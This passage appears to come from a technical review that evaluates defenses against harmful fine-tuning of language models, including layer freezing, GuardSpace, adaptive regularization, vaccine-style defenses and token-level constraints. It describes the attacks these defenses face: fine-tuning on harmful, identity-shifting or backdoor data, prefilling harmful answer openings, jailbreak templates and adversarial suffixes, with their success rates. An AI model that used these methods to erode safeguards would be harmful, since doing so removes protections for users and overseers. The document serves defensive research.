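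The point at which protection fails also depends on which score is used. Llama's refusal rate dropped sharply between 5% and 15% harmful data, but its unsafe rate rose more gradually. The freeze prevented about 91% of the rise in unsafe responses at 5% harmful data, 42% at 15% and 25% at 35%, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges. This decline in protection looks much like SPPFT's, whereas the refusal rate alone would suggest a sudden collapse.

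Freezing the lower layers protected other models to varying degrees. After training on 25 examples, all harmful, OLMo-2-7B refused 95% to 98% of requests with its lower layers frozen, compared with 10% to 18% with nothing frozen. With the same number of harmful examples and the lower layers frozen, Tulu-3-8B refused 21% to 52% and Qwen2.5-14B refused 33% to 60%. The matched control for Qwen refused 26% to 35%, so much of the benefit there may have come from restricting the training in any way, rather than from freezing the lower layers in particular.

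Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze can protect a customer whose data are accidentally a few percent harmful, but not against someone who deliberately chooses the percentage. The evidence supports this for small datasets, but a customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would supply 500 harmful examples, far more than any of their experiments used.

The researchers also applied their repair to the mixed runs, removing the largest components of the weight update after training. Removing four components restored the refusal rate to between 98% and 100% in all nine runs, including those with 35% harmful data. The minimum number of components they had to remove tended to rise with the harmful share. One was enough in two of three runs at 5%, every run at 15% needed two, and one run at 35% needed four. A provider would have to choose the number without knowing the harmful share,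 and the sizes of the components did not reliably indicate how many to remove.

### GuardSpace and competing methods up to 20%

GuardSpace uses a projector to keep an adapter from changing the model's response to sampled harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics with up to 20% harmful data. The model's harmful score was 2.4% before fine-tuning.

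| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Lisa, starting from the aligned model | 14.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

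AsFT's harmful score rose to more than 20% by the end of the sweep, while GuardSpace's showed no upward trend, which fits the design of its projector. But for an unseen harmful input x, the adapter changes a layer's output by BAPx, where B and A are the trained matrices and P is the projector. Unless Px is zero, doubling BA doubles this change. More harmful examples could therefore still break the defense by producing a larger adapter, but the sweep does not extend far enough to test this.

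The results without a defense are erratic. Plain LoRA's harmful score fell from 56.0% to 34.0% as the share of harmful examples rose from 10% to 15%, then climbed to 60.0% at 20%. If the test used 250 prompts, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of prompts. The 22-point drop is too large to explain that way, so the training runs themselves probably varied. This variation also distorts the share of erosion prevented. SafeInstr appears to prevent 72% of it at 10% harmful data, −10% at 15% and 28% at 20%, although its own harmful score rose at every step. GuardSpace's scores are low consistently enough that its result doesn't depend on any single run.

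### Adaptive regularization with entirely harmful data

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, leave all the weights that a customer trains free to change and adjust the training loss according to how dangerous the data look. A safety critic gives each example or batch a risk score s between 0 and 1. The critic can be a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states before it answers, or a separate language model that grades the answers. The loss is then

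(1 − β) · task loss + β · KL, where β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

KL measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original model's. When the critic's risk estimate is high, β rises and training keeps the model closer to its original behavior.

Goel and colleagues list harmful shares from 1% to 100%. Their main experiment used the 100% share, training five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Plain fine-tuning produced harmful rates of 96% to 97%. Adaptive regularization produced rates of 1.7% to 9.1%, preventing at least 96% of the safety loss in every model. The "1–9%" that the paper highlights is the harmful rate under adaptive regularization, not the share of harmful data.

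Entirely harmful data severely test a frozen layer but may be easy for a method that depends on detection, because the critic can keep β near its maximum throughout and never has to distinguish harmful data from ordinary data. A constraint of fixed strength did nearly as well, with harmful rates of 4.3% to 14.0%. Adapting the strength should matter more in mixtures, where a harmful example may share a batch with several ordinary ones. If the critic averages its scores over the batch, one harmful example in eight would raise the risk score only slightly.

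The method was less reliable against identity-shifting data, which contained no harmful examples in the 2023 version by Qi and colleagues. After training on 100 identity-shifting examples, Qwen2.5-7B answered 22.8% of harmful requests without a defense and 16.0% with adaptive regularization, compared with 3.4% before training. The method therefore prevented 35% of the increase in this model, and between 19% and 96% across the five models. Even with the defense, three of the five ended up less safe than after training on 300 harmful examples. The critic probably classified the requests as harmless and relaxed the constraint, so a sweep that varies only the number of openly harmful examples would not reveal this weakness.

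### When a sweep ends without a failure

The tests of SPPFT and of the layer freeze raise the share of harmful examples until most of the protection is gone. GuardSpace was tested only up to 200 harmful examples in 1,000 and showed no sign of failure. The repair that removes four components still worked at 35%, the highest share in its mixtures. Adaptive regularization still protected the model when all the data was harmful, but that test used only 300 examples, and a larger number could be tried.

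A sweep in which a defense never fails gives a lower bound on how much harmful data it can withstand under one training recipe. Extrapolating beyond the last point tested is risky, as Li and colleagues' results for Phi-3 with SPPFT illustrate. The model's harmful rate was 7.1% after training on ordinary data alone and 8.1% with 50 harmful examples, which looks as flat as GuardSpace's curve. The rate then rose to 23.3% with 100 examples and 78.8% with 200, so a sweep that stopped at 50 would have shown almost no effect of harmful data.

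Even the lower bound requires evidence that the attack worked without the defense. Lee and colleagues could not assess the freeze on OLMo-2-13B with five or ten harmful examples, because neither number removed refusal from the undefended model. Ten examples did remove refusal from the undefended Yi-1.5-9B, and with the freeze that model's refusal rate stayed at 85% to 93%. But the rate also stayed at 80% to 87% with the matched control, so the result is only weak evidence about which layers a provider should freeze.

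## Learning rate and training length: six defenses trained past their tests

The sweeps over harmful examples kept the learning rate and training length fixed. These settings also affect how much safety a model loses, because they limit how far training can move the weights. A defense that only slows training can therefore look protective, and one that works with a low learning rate and a short run may fail when the customer raises the learning rate or trains longer.

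### How far training moves the weights

A run that makes E passes over N examples in batches of b takes E·N/b steps. AdamW, a common optimizer, rescales the gradient so that a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate η in one step. Over the whole run, a weight can therefore travel about

η · E · N / b

It travels that far only if every step goes in the same direction. If the steps point in random directions, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Many runs also lower the learning rate toward zero by the end, which shortens the distance further.

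The formula helps explain why a harsher recipe did so much more damage to Llama-2 in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. For one pass over about 50,000 Alpaca examples, the recommended recipe (a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and batches of 128) takes about 390 steps and allows a distance of 0.008. The harsher recipe (5×10⁻⁵ and batches of 16) takes about 3,130 steps and allows 0.16, 20 times as far. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before each step, so it reduces the number of steps just as a larger batch does.

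The model that Lu and colleagues held at a nearly constant distance from its original weights still became far more harmful, so distance alone does not determine how much safety a model loses.

### A safer run that has learned less

Suppose a defense only shrinks every training update to a third of its size. The defended run would end about where plain fine-tuning was a third of the way through.

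| Run | Steps | Task accuracy | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 30% | 2% |
| Plain fine-tuning, early checkpoint | 300 | 45% | 12% |
| Plain fine-tuning, end | 900 | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning with the defense, end | 900 | 45% | 12% |

The defense did no better than stopping plain fine-tuning early. At the checkpoint where plain fine-tuning reached 45% accuracy, the same as the defended model's final accuracy, both had a harmful rate of 12%. Comparing the two models only at the end of training makes the defense seem to have prevented (32 − 12) / (32 − 2) = 67% of the erosion, but the defended model had gained only 15 points of accuracy, half as many as the undefended one. To show a benefit, the developers would have to train the defended model until it reached 60% accuracy and find a harmful rate below 32%.

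Elastic weight consolidation may preserve safety partly by making the model learn less. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, it made the model trained on code much safer, but that model solved fewer than half as many programming problems as the one trained without a defense. Comparing it with a checkpoint from the undefended run that has the same task score would show how much of the safety gain came from learning less.

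### Whether better settings prevent the erosion

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data often comes from poor training settings rather than an inherent trade-off. They varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of passes over the data while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. The best settings they found lowered the harmful rate on AdvBench, measured by keyword search, from 15.96% to 4.62%. With Alpaca as the training data, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%.

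The researchers knew that gentler training might teach the model less, so they gave the gentler runs more passes over the data and measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. But Llama-2-7B-Chat could already follow instructions before this training. A run that changed no weights would keep the original model's score, so the test can't show whether the model learned what it was supposed to from the customer's data in the gentler runs.

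Results on other models and tests are less favorable to the claim. Each cell gives the result with ordinary settings, then with the best settings. All the models were trained on Dolly.

| Model | Harmful rate, AdvBench | Harmful rate, WildJailbreak | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% / 4.62% | 57.50% / 48.85% | 80.48 / 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% / 13.27% | 83.10% / 66.70% | 88.57 / 80.00 |
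| Phi-3-3B | 49.04% / 18.27% | 79.95% / 65.65% | 82.86 / 77.62 |

Better settings made every model safer on both tests, with large gains on AdvBench. But Qwen and Phi still answered more than a tenth of the AdvBench requests, and all three models answered about half or more of the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak. The comparison leaves out the rates before fine-tuning, so the models may have had some of these weaknesses from the start. Scores on harmless prompts fell by 5 to 9 points, so the models became safer partly by becoming less helpful.

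The dataset also mattered. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, Llama-2 answered none of the harmful requests and scored 4.83 on MT-Bench, better than after ordinary training on Dolly. Mixing safety examples into Dolly worked about as well as tuning the settings. The resulting harmful rate was 4.81%, which differed from the best-tuned run by one AdvBench request.

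Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training:

averageₜ = m · averageₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) · weightsₜ

They say the average retains the original model's safety, and with m = 0.25 it cut the harmful rate on Dolly to 2.70%. But under this formula, the original weights make up 0.25 of the average after one step, 0.0625 after two, and less than one in a million after ten. If training instead continued from the averaged weights, each step would shrink by a quarter, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate. The model would not stay close to its starting point over thousands of steps under either reading, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

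The DataRx experiments measured task accuracy, which better tests whether a gentle recipe still teaches the task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral on seven tasks at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴. The higher rate did substantially more damage to safety in all three models and on most tasks, which supports Kim and colleagues. It also gave higher accuracy on most tasks, so an honest customer has a reason to choose it. Even the lower rate substantially damaged Mistral's safety. Mistral was the least safe of the three before fine-tuning, when it answered 65.5% of the requests in DirectHarm4.

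The low-rate runs in the DataRx comparison may have needed more passes over the data to match the accuracy of the high-rate runs. Kim and colleagues added passes but didn't measure how well the model did a specific task. Combining the two designs would show how much safety is still lost when low-rate and high-rate runs learn the task equally well.

Theory suggests that some loss of safety would remain. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SPF, attribute the decline in safety during long fine-tuning to the conflict between the safety and task gradients. To a first approximation, a step that conflicts with safety raises the safety loss in proportion to its size, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would leave the total increase unchanged. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive limits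 on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding capability. These limits are compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, because poor training settings can cause much more loss of safety than the task requires, but they count against the stronger claim that good settings prevent any loss of safety.

### Defenses at different learning rates

If the learning rate changes the damage this much, a comparison of defenses at one rate may not hold at another. AsFT, the strongest competitor in GuardSpace's main experiment, is one of the few methods whose developers checked this. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it at several learning rates with SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign, the two methods that mix in safety examples. Those two kept the model safe only within a narrow range of rates, and their harmful scores rose rapidly outside it, while AsFT's score stayed low over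 a wider range.

The form of AsFT's penalty makes this plausible. It grows with the square of the part of the update ΔW that is perpendicular to the alignment direction (the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned version's):

total loss = task loss + λ · ‖perpendicular part of ΔW‖²

The penalty restrains the update more strongly as the update grows. SafeInstr has no term that limits the size of the update and relies instead on the safety examples to counteract the damage. A training recipe that suits one data mixture may not suit another, which fits SafeInstr's uneven results in the earlier comparisons, where the training settings differed.

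Some of AsFT's robustness may come from the model learning less at high learning rates. Yang and colleagues found that updates from harmful training were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, so the penalty applies to nearly all of such an update and acts much like a general limit on how far the weights move. Their control, which penalizes only the part along the alignment direction, did not reduce harmfulness, but it also left most of the update unpenalized. In discussing the learning-rate sweep, they cover harmful scores but do not compare task accuracy at each rate.

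At the default learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, AsFT didn't prevent the model from learning the task. After ten passes over the news data with 10% harmful examples, AsFT and plain fine-tuning both reached 84.3% accuracy, although AsFT's harmful score was much lower. Accuracy dropped only when AsFT's regularization strength, λ, was set above 10. In the same study, more training steps didn't always do more damage. When the training set grew from 500 to 2,500 examples with the same harmful share, the number of steps rose from about 625 to 3,125. Without a defense, the harmful score was 12.4% at both the smallest and largest sizes and never exceeded 17.6% in between.

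A penalty that stays in the loss can set a limit that longer training does not remove. Take a single weight θ that starts at 0 and would have to reach 1 to fit the customer's data perfectly:

(1 − β) · (θ − 1)² + β · θ²

This loss is lowest at θ = 1 − β. With β = 0.9, θ settles at 0.1 whether training runs for a thousand steps or a million, as long as the learning rate is small enough for it to converge. The adaptive regularization of Goel and colleagues has this form, with the KL term in place of θ², and its protection lasted through 20 passes over harmful data. If the provider shrinks the steps or stops early instead, the minimum stays at θ = 1, and a customer who keeps training will reach it.

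### Training six defended models for longer

Defenses that act before fine-tuning can't rely on a penalty during the customer's training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested how long such defenses last when someone downloads a model and keeps training it on harmful data. They reviewed 15 defenses and tested six, which work in different ways:

- Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal representations.
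- VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples where the model does worst.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to forget harmful answers even when its weights change slightly.
- Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalizes any progress that the step makes.
- CTRAP also simulates a harmful step, then trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.
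- SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that undoing this should damage its ability to follow instructions.

The first four are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. CTRAP and SDD are meant to make the model useless if it does.

The researchers applied each defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They then fine-tuned every defended model, and the four originals, on 9,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails paired with compliant answers. Each run used LoRA adapters and made three passes over the data, for 3,375 steps at a batch size of eight. They trained each model once at each of three peak learning rates (10⁻⁵, 3×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴), which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones.

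They measured each model at 21 checkpoints, closely spaced at first and further apart later. Harmfulness is the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen requests. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful purpose, so an average of 0.5 does not mean the model answered half the requests. Capability is the average accuracy on 600 questions from four public tests of knowledge and common sense.

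In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its harmfulness score rose by 0.022 to 0.520, with an average of 0.372. In most runs, the rise came during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses did little to delay it. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

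The comparison with the undefended model is more informative than the count of 72 out of 72, because that count includes a rise of only 0.022, and a defense that allowed so small an increase would have worked. On Llama-3.1, however, the model was almost equally harmful after the attack whether or not the developer had applied a defense.

### Runs that did not produce a useful harmful model

An attacker usually wants a model that is harmful and capable, so Zloczower and colleagues tracked harmfulness and capability scores together. These four runs at the highest learning rate ended very differently.

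| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright on Llama-2, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP reduced the model's capability somewhat on Zephyr, but far less than the collapse it was designed to cause. With VAA on Qwen3, capability fell to about the level of random guessing on a test where most questions offer four answers. That model would be of little use to an attacker, and its harmfulness had also fallen from its peak.

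VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general result. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But the defense had lowered the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, which removed more than half of its margin over the guessing score of about 0.25. A developer would probably not release a model that had lost this much capability, and a less capable model may also write less useful answers to harmful requests.

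Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. Each run used a single random seed, one harmful dataset and one training objective. The SAM-unlearning models used an adapted method, because the original removed knowledge of biological weapons. For four of the defenses, the researchers chose the configuration partly by its score on the same 600 capability questions. The three-pass limit is also arbitrary, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr after more training.

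The early checkpoints may overstate the minimum number of steps an attack needs to break the defenses, because the learning rate climbed from zero over the first 337 steps. A checkpoint at step 100 has had much less effective training than a short attack designed to end there. The runs still show that the defenses did not last.

### What carries over to frozen parameters

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the design of these defenses, which protect the model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack. Later training can move the model beyond that region. This explanation doesn't apply to weights that a provider freezes or to GuardSpace's projector, because the freeze stays in force and the projector blocks the same directions at every training step. The figures from the 72 runs don't carry over to these methods either, because none of the six defenses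 freezes parameters during the customer's training.

The concern applies to the weights that remain free, because freezing the others does not limit how far these can move. In the re-test of SPPFT, 100 harmful examples were enough to get around the frozen layers, so a long attack is not necessary. Longer training also defeated the repair that deletes the two largest components of an update.

The effect of longer training on a frozen model is less certain when the data is harmless. The main SPPFT results come from three passes. Wang and colleagues found that drift accumulates during harmless fine-tuning, which is a reason to test longer runs. The protection should last if this drift does its damage in the layers that SPPFT freezes, but if changes to the free layers can cause the same damage more slowly, the harmful rate will keep rising after the third pass.

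Undertraining probably does not explain SPPFT's success on harmless data, because freezing the much larger block of upper layers in Llama-3 protected the model far less. GuardSpace's models were more accurate on their tasks than those trained with plain LoRA, so they don't appear to have learned less. Undertraining is harder to rule out for the runs that trained only the last layer of OLMo-2, since they had no task score.

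A test of parameter freezing should therefore include several learning rates, including the one that gives each method its best task score. The same rate may be too low for a model with most layers frozen, which would then look safe only because it learned slowly. Saving checkpoints lets an experimenter compare how often models respond harmfully at equal task scores. Zloczower and colleagues also borrow a check from earlier research on attacks against machine learning, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original test was too short. A provider can limit the number of training steps on its own servers, but it can't limit them for someone who downloads the weights.

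## Jailbreak prompts, prefilled answers and judges that disagree

A fine-tuned model's apparent safety also depends on how the test presents harmful requests and scores the answers. The main results for SPPFT and for its 2026 re-test come from plain AdvBench requests. An aligned model usually refuses such requests with a stock phrase. A fine-tuned model can still do this, yet give harmful help when something changes how its answer begins.

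In a jailbreak test, researchers disguise the harmful request or add text that makes a refusal less likely. In a prefilling test, they write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. They can also change the prompt template, for example by removing the system prompt, without changing the request. They need to score the original model under each condition too, because it may fail some of these tests even before fine-tuning.

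### How far into an answer alignment reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's safety depends on the opening words of its answers. It used HEx-PHI, the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' 2023 fine-tuning study. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then started the unaligned Llama-2's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. Its harmful rate was 2.1%, compared with 68.6% when it wrote its own opening. For unaligned Gemma-7B, the same opening lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary writing that a text that starts as a refusal normally continues as one. Alignment training could therefore make a model look safe on plain requests by changing only the first few tokens of its answers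 (the words or word pieces that a model produces one at a time).

To find out whether it does, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They showed the aligned and unaligned models the same instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token v:

difference at position k = Σᵥ p_aligned(v) · log(p_aligned(v) / p_unaligned(v))

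The KL divergence between the models is zero when they agree. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much larger at the first few positions in the answer than at later ones.

The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose alignment lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, but a user who supplies the first token still gets the rest with probability 0.8.

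The prefilling test used the beginnings of the same harmful answers, with no system prompt. The table shows the rates of harmful answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat and for a version that the researchers had trained to recover from a harmful start.

| Tokens prefilled | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

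The recovery training used 256 harmful instructions. Half the time, the researchers trained the model to switch to a refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Otherwise, they trained it to refuse from the start. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own answers. The success rate of adversarial suffixes on AdvBench also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0%. These figures average the three most successful of ten attempts to find a suffix, which is sensible because an attacker would also keep the best one.

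*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also links deeper alignment to better resistance against prefilling. In three models, total suppression of harmful tokens was about three times as strong with a staged form of preference training as with standard training. The difference persisted between positions 20 and 100, where suppression averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard training.

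Recovery training also gave some protection against later fine-tuning. After training on the SAMSum chat-summary dataset, the recovery-trained Llama had a harmful rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. These rates were measured on plain requests, so they do not show whether the resistance to prefilling survived the fine-tuning.

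### Limiting change to the first five tokens

When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest for the first tokens of each answer. The harmful rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This suggested a defense that leaves every weight free but limits how far training can change the model's opening words. For each token in a training answer, the defense replaces the usual loss with

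−(2/β) · log σ(β · log r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the probability that the model now gives the token divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r = 1 and w = 1, so the defense has no effect. If training then raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, r = 100. With β = 2, w is about 0.0002, and further training on the example barely raises that token's probability. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

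The limit is inactive at first, so a few large training steps could remove the model's refusals before the limit takes effect. To prevent this, the researchers added a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows Llama's harmful rates with the limit alone, the warm-up alone, and both together. SQL is a set of questions to translate into database queries, and the backdoor row covers requests that contain the trigger.

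| Training data | Plain fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor data | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

When models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, combining the warm-up with the limit prevented 96% of the loss of safety, and the warm-up alone prevented none. On SAMSum, the warm-up alone prevented about 90% and the limit alone about 1%. Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the safety gain mostly to their training objective, which is right for the harmful examples but wrong for SAMSum.

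Their measurements help explain the result on SAMSum. Ten steps of plain fine-tuning raised the harmful rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. The researchers suggest that Llama assigns very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the summaries lack. The first steps therefore make large corrections to the opening tokens, which may also disturb refusals. An experimenter who leaves warm-up out of the undefended run may therefore credit a defense with preventing damage that this routine setting would have avoided.

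The researchers also tried applying the same limit to every token. With β = 2, the harmful rate after harmful training was 0.5%, but a model trained on GSM8K solved 2.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% after plain fine-tuning. With β = 0.1, the harmful rate was 86.2%. Strong limits on early tokens were therefore enough to protect the model on plain requests while still letting it learn. A matched control would apply equally strong limits to five later tokens in the answer.

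The paper reports prefilling results for the original and recovery-trained models, but not for models fine-tuned with the limit. This omission is serious because the defense barely constrains tokens after the fifth. Even if the defense preserved the original Llama's behavior perfectly, the harmful rate would be 42.1% with five tokens prefilled. Harmful training could raise that rate further by changing the later tokens, so the 4.6% in the table applies only when the model writes its own opening.

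### The token limit in a later comparison

Goel and colleagues used this method, which Qi, Panda and colleagues called constrained SFT, as the fixed-strength baseline for their adaptive regularization. Constrained SFT came close to the adaptive method after training on openly harmful examples, but did much worse on backdoor data. In four of the five models, plain fine-tuning on backdoor data produced harmful rates of 90.3% to 94.7% when the trigger was present. Constrained SFT lowered these to 21.0–46.0%, and adaptive regularization lowered them to 3.7–18.0%. In the fifth model, Phi-3.5-mini, the backdoor hardly worked even without a defense.

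Results on identity-shifting data also varied by model. Constrained SFT lowered the harmful rate from 19.7% to 2.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 22.8% to 20.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. So the low rates the original study found for Llama-2 and Gemma on these two kinds of data do not hold for every newer model. Goel and colleagues were testing a competing method of their own, and their main results do not include prefilling.

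### Jailbreaks after a repair, and a filter that reads one token

Among the methods that act on particular weights, two post-training repairs have been tested with jailbreak prompts. NeST's low harmful rate on models fine-tuned for particular jobs was measured with such prompts. The other repair removes the largest components of the weight update, and Lee and colleagues tested it with jailbreak templates. They counted only the 13 combinations of template and training run in which the original model refused. The repair held in 12 of these and failed in one run with a five-turn conversation. Counting only these cases is fair because the repair can't be expected to add resistance that the original model lacked.

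These results do not carry over to frozen layers or projected updates. A repair corrects the model after the harmful training, whereas a model trained with frozen layers can learn new ways to comply, some of which may appear only when the opening of its answer is prefilled. The direct test would be to prefill answers for the SPPFT and GuardSpace models trained on ordinary data, as well as for the original models and the matched controls.

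A defense can also rely on the opening of an answer when it decides which training data are dangerous. GradShield, the filter by Hu and colleagues, needs a safety score that it can differentiate, so it uses the model's raw scores for two possible first tokens after a harmful request:

safety = score("I") − score("Sure")

The score for "Sure" also rose when the harmful training answers began with "I can help", so the signal is not limited to answers that begin with "Sure". But it does not directly measure changes further into an answer. A model trained on the filtered data could still refuse plain requests but become easier to steer by prefilling, so a prefilling test would be especially informative.

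### Keywords, judges and degrees of harm

A keyword search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it often counts everything except a stock refusal as harmful. A judge model reads the request and the response together, and a graded score also measures how harmful or useful the response is. Applying a cutoff to that score can discard this detail. The 2023 study, for example, did not count a response scored 4 out of 5 toward the harmful rate.

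Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests with both the judge Llama-Guard and a search for standard refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of each response. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses (10.6%). In 8,917 of these (92%), Llama-Guard rated the response safe although the search found no refusal phrase. For example, one model repeated a request for data-stealing software and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical". In the other 736, the search found a refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated the response unsafe.

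Judges disagree more in some cases than in others, so the choice of judge can change which defense looks best. When Lee and colleagues trained only the top four layers of Qwen2.5-14B on harmful examples, the model explicitly refused 1% to 3% of requests. This would look like a complete failure under a keyword search alone, yet Llama-Guard classified at most 2% of the responses as unsafe. The same kind of training also left Llama-3.1-8B with almost no explicit refusals, but 70% to 75% of its responses were unsafe.

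Judges make mistakes too. The one that Fraser and colleagues used had agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 in its developers' tests, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two harm measures can also rank models differently on the same benchmark. Goel and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI after harmful fine-tuning with adaptive regularization, and found an attack success rate of 1.7% for Phi-3.5-mini and 5.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Phi did worse on their second measure, a harmful score from 0 to 1, with 0.133 compared with Qwen's 0.085.

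Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the responses to requests involving hate speech were. They used Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. Of two compliant responses to the same request for insults, a vague remark about the economy scored 0.040 and a list of slurs and insults scored 0.899.

Fine-tuning on Dolly made both Mistral and Llama comply more often. It also raised the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's compliant responses, but the average toxicity of Llama's changed much less. Similar increases in compliance can therefore lead to different amounts of harm.

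But toxicity scores can't replace judging whether a model complied. One Llama response that scolded the user for a racist request scored 0.548, almost as much as a death threat that the model wrote on request (0.571). The scores are also of little use for other kinds of harm, such as politely worded instructions for a crime. A useful measure for requests to write attack software would have to check whether the code works.

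### One defense under three scorers

Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a model before fine-tuning, after plain fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with a defense. The response counts here are invented.

| Response | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| No refusal phrase, but no harmful help | 5 | 5 | 60 |
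| Harmful, but too vague or wrong to be useful | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful and useful | 0 | 70 | 10 |

Scoring the same responses in three ways gives very different results for the defense.

| What counts as harmful | Before / plain / defended | Share of erosion prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Any response without a refusal phrase | 5% / 95% / 80% | 17% |
| Any response with harmful content | 0% / 90% / 20% | 78% |
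| Only harmful and useful responses | 0% / 70% / 10% | 86% |

If the provider's limit is a harmful rate of 25%, the defense fails with the keyword search and passes with either of the other scorers. Each scorer's result is correct by its own definition. They disagree because the defense has mostly replaced harmful answers with safe ones that don't sound like refusals, which the keyword search counts as harmful. The keyword result does show that the model no longer declines clearly, but it is a poor estimate of harm.

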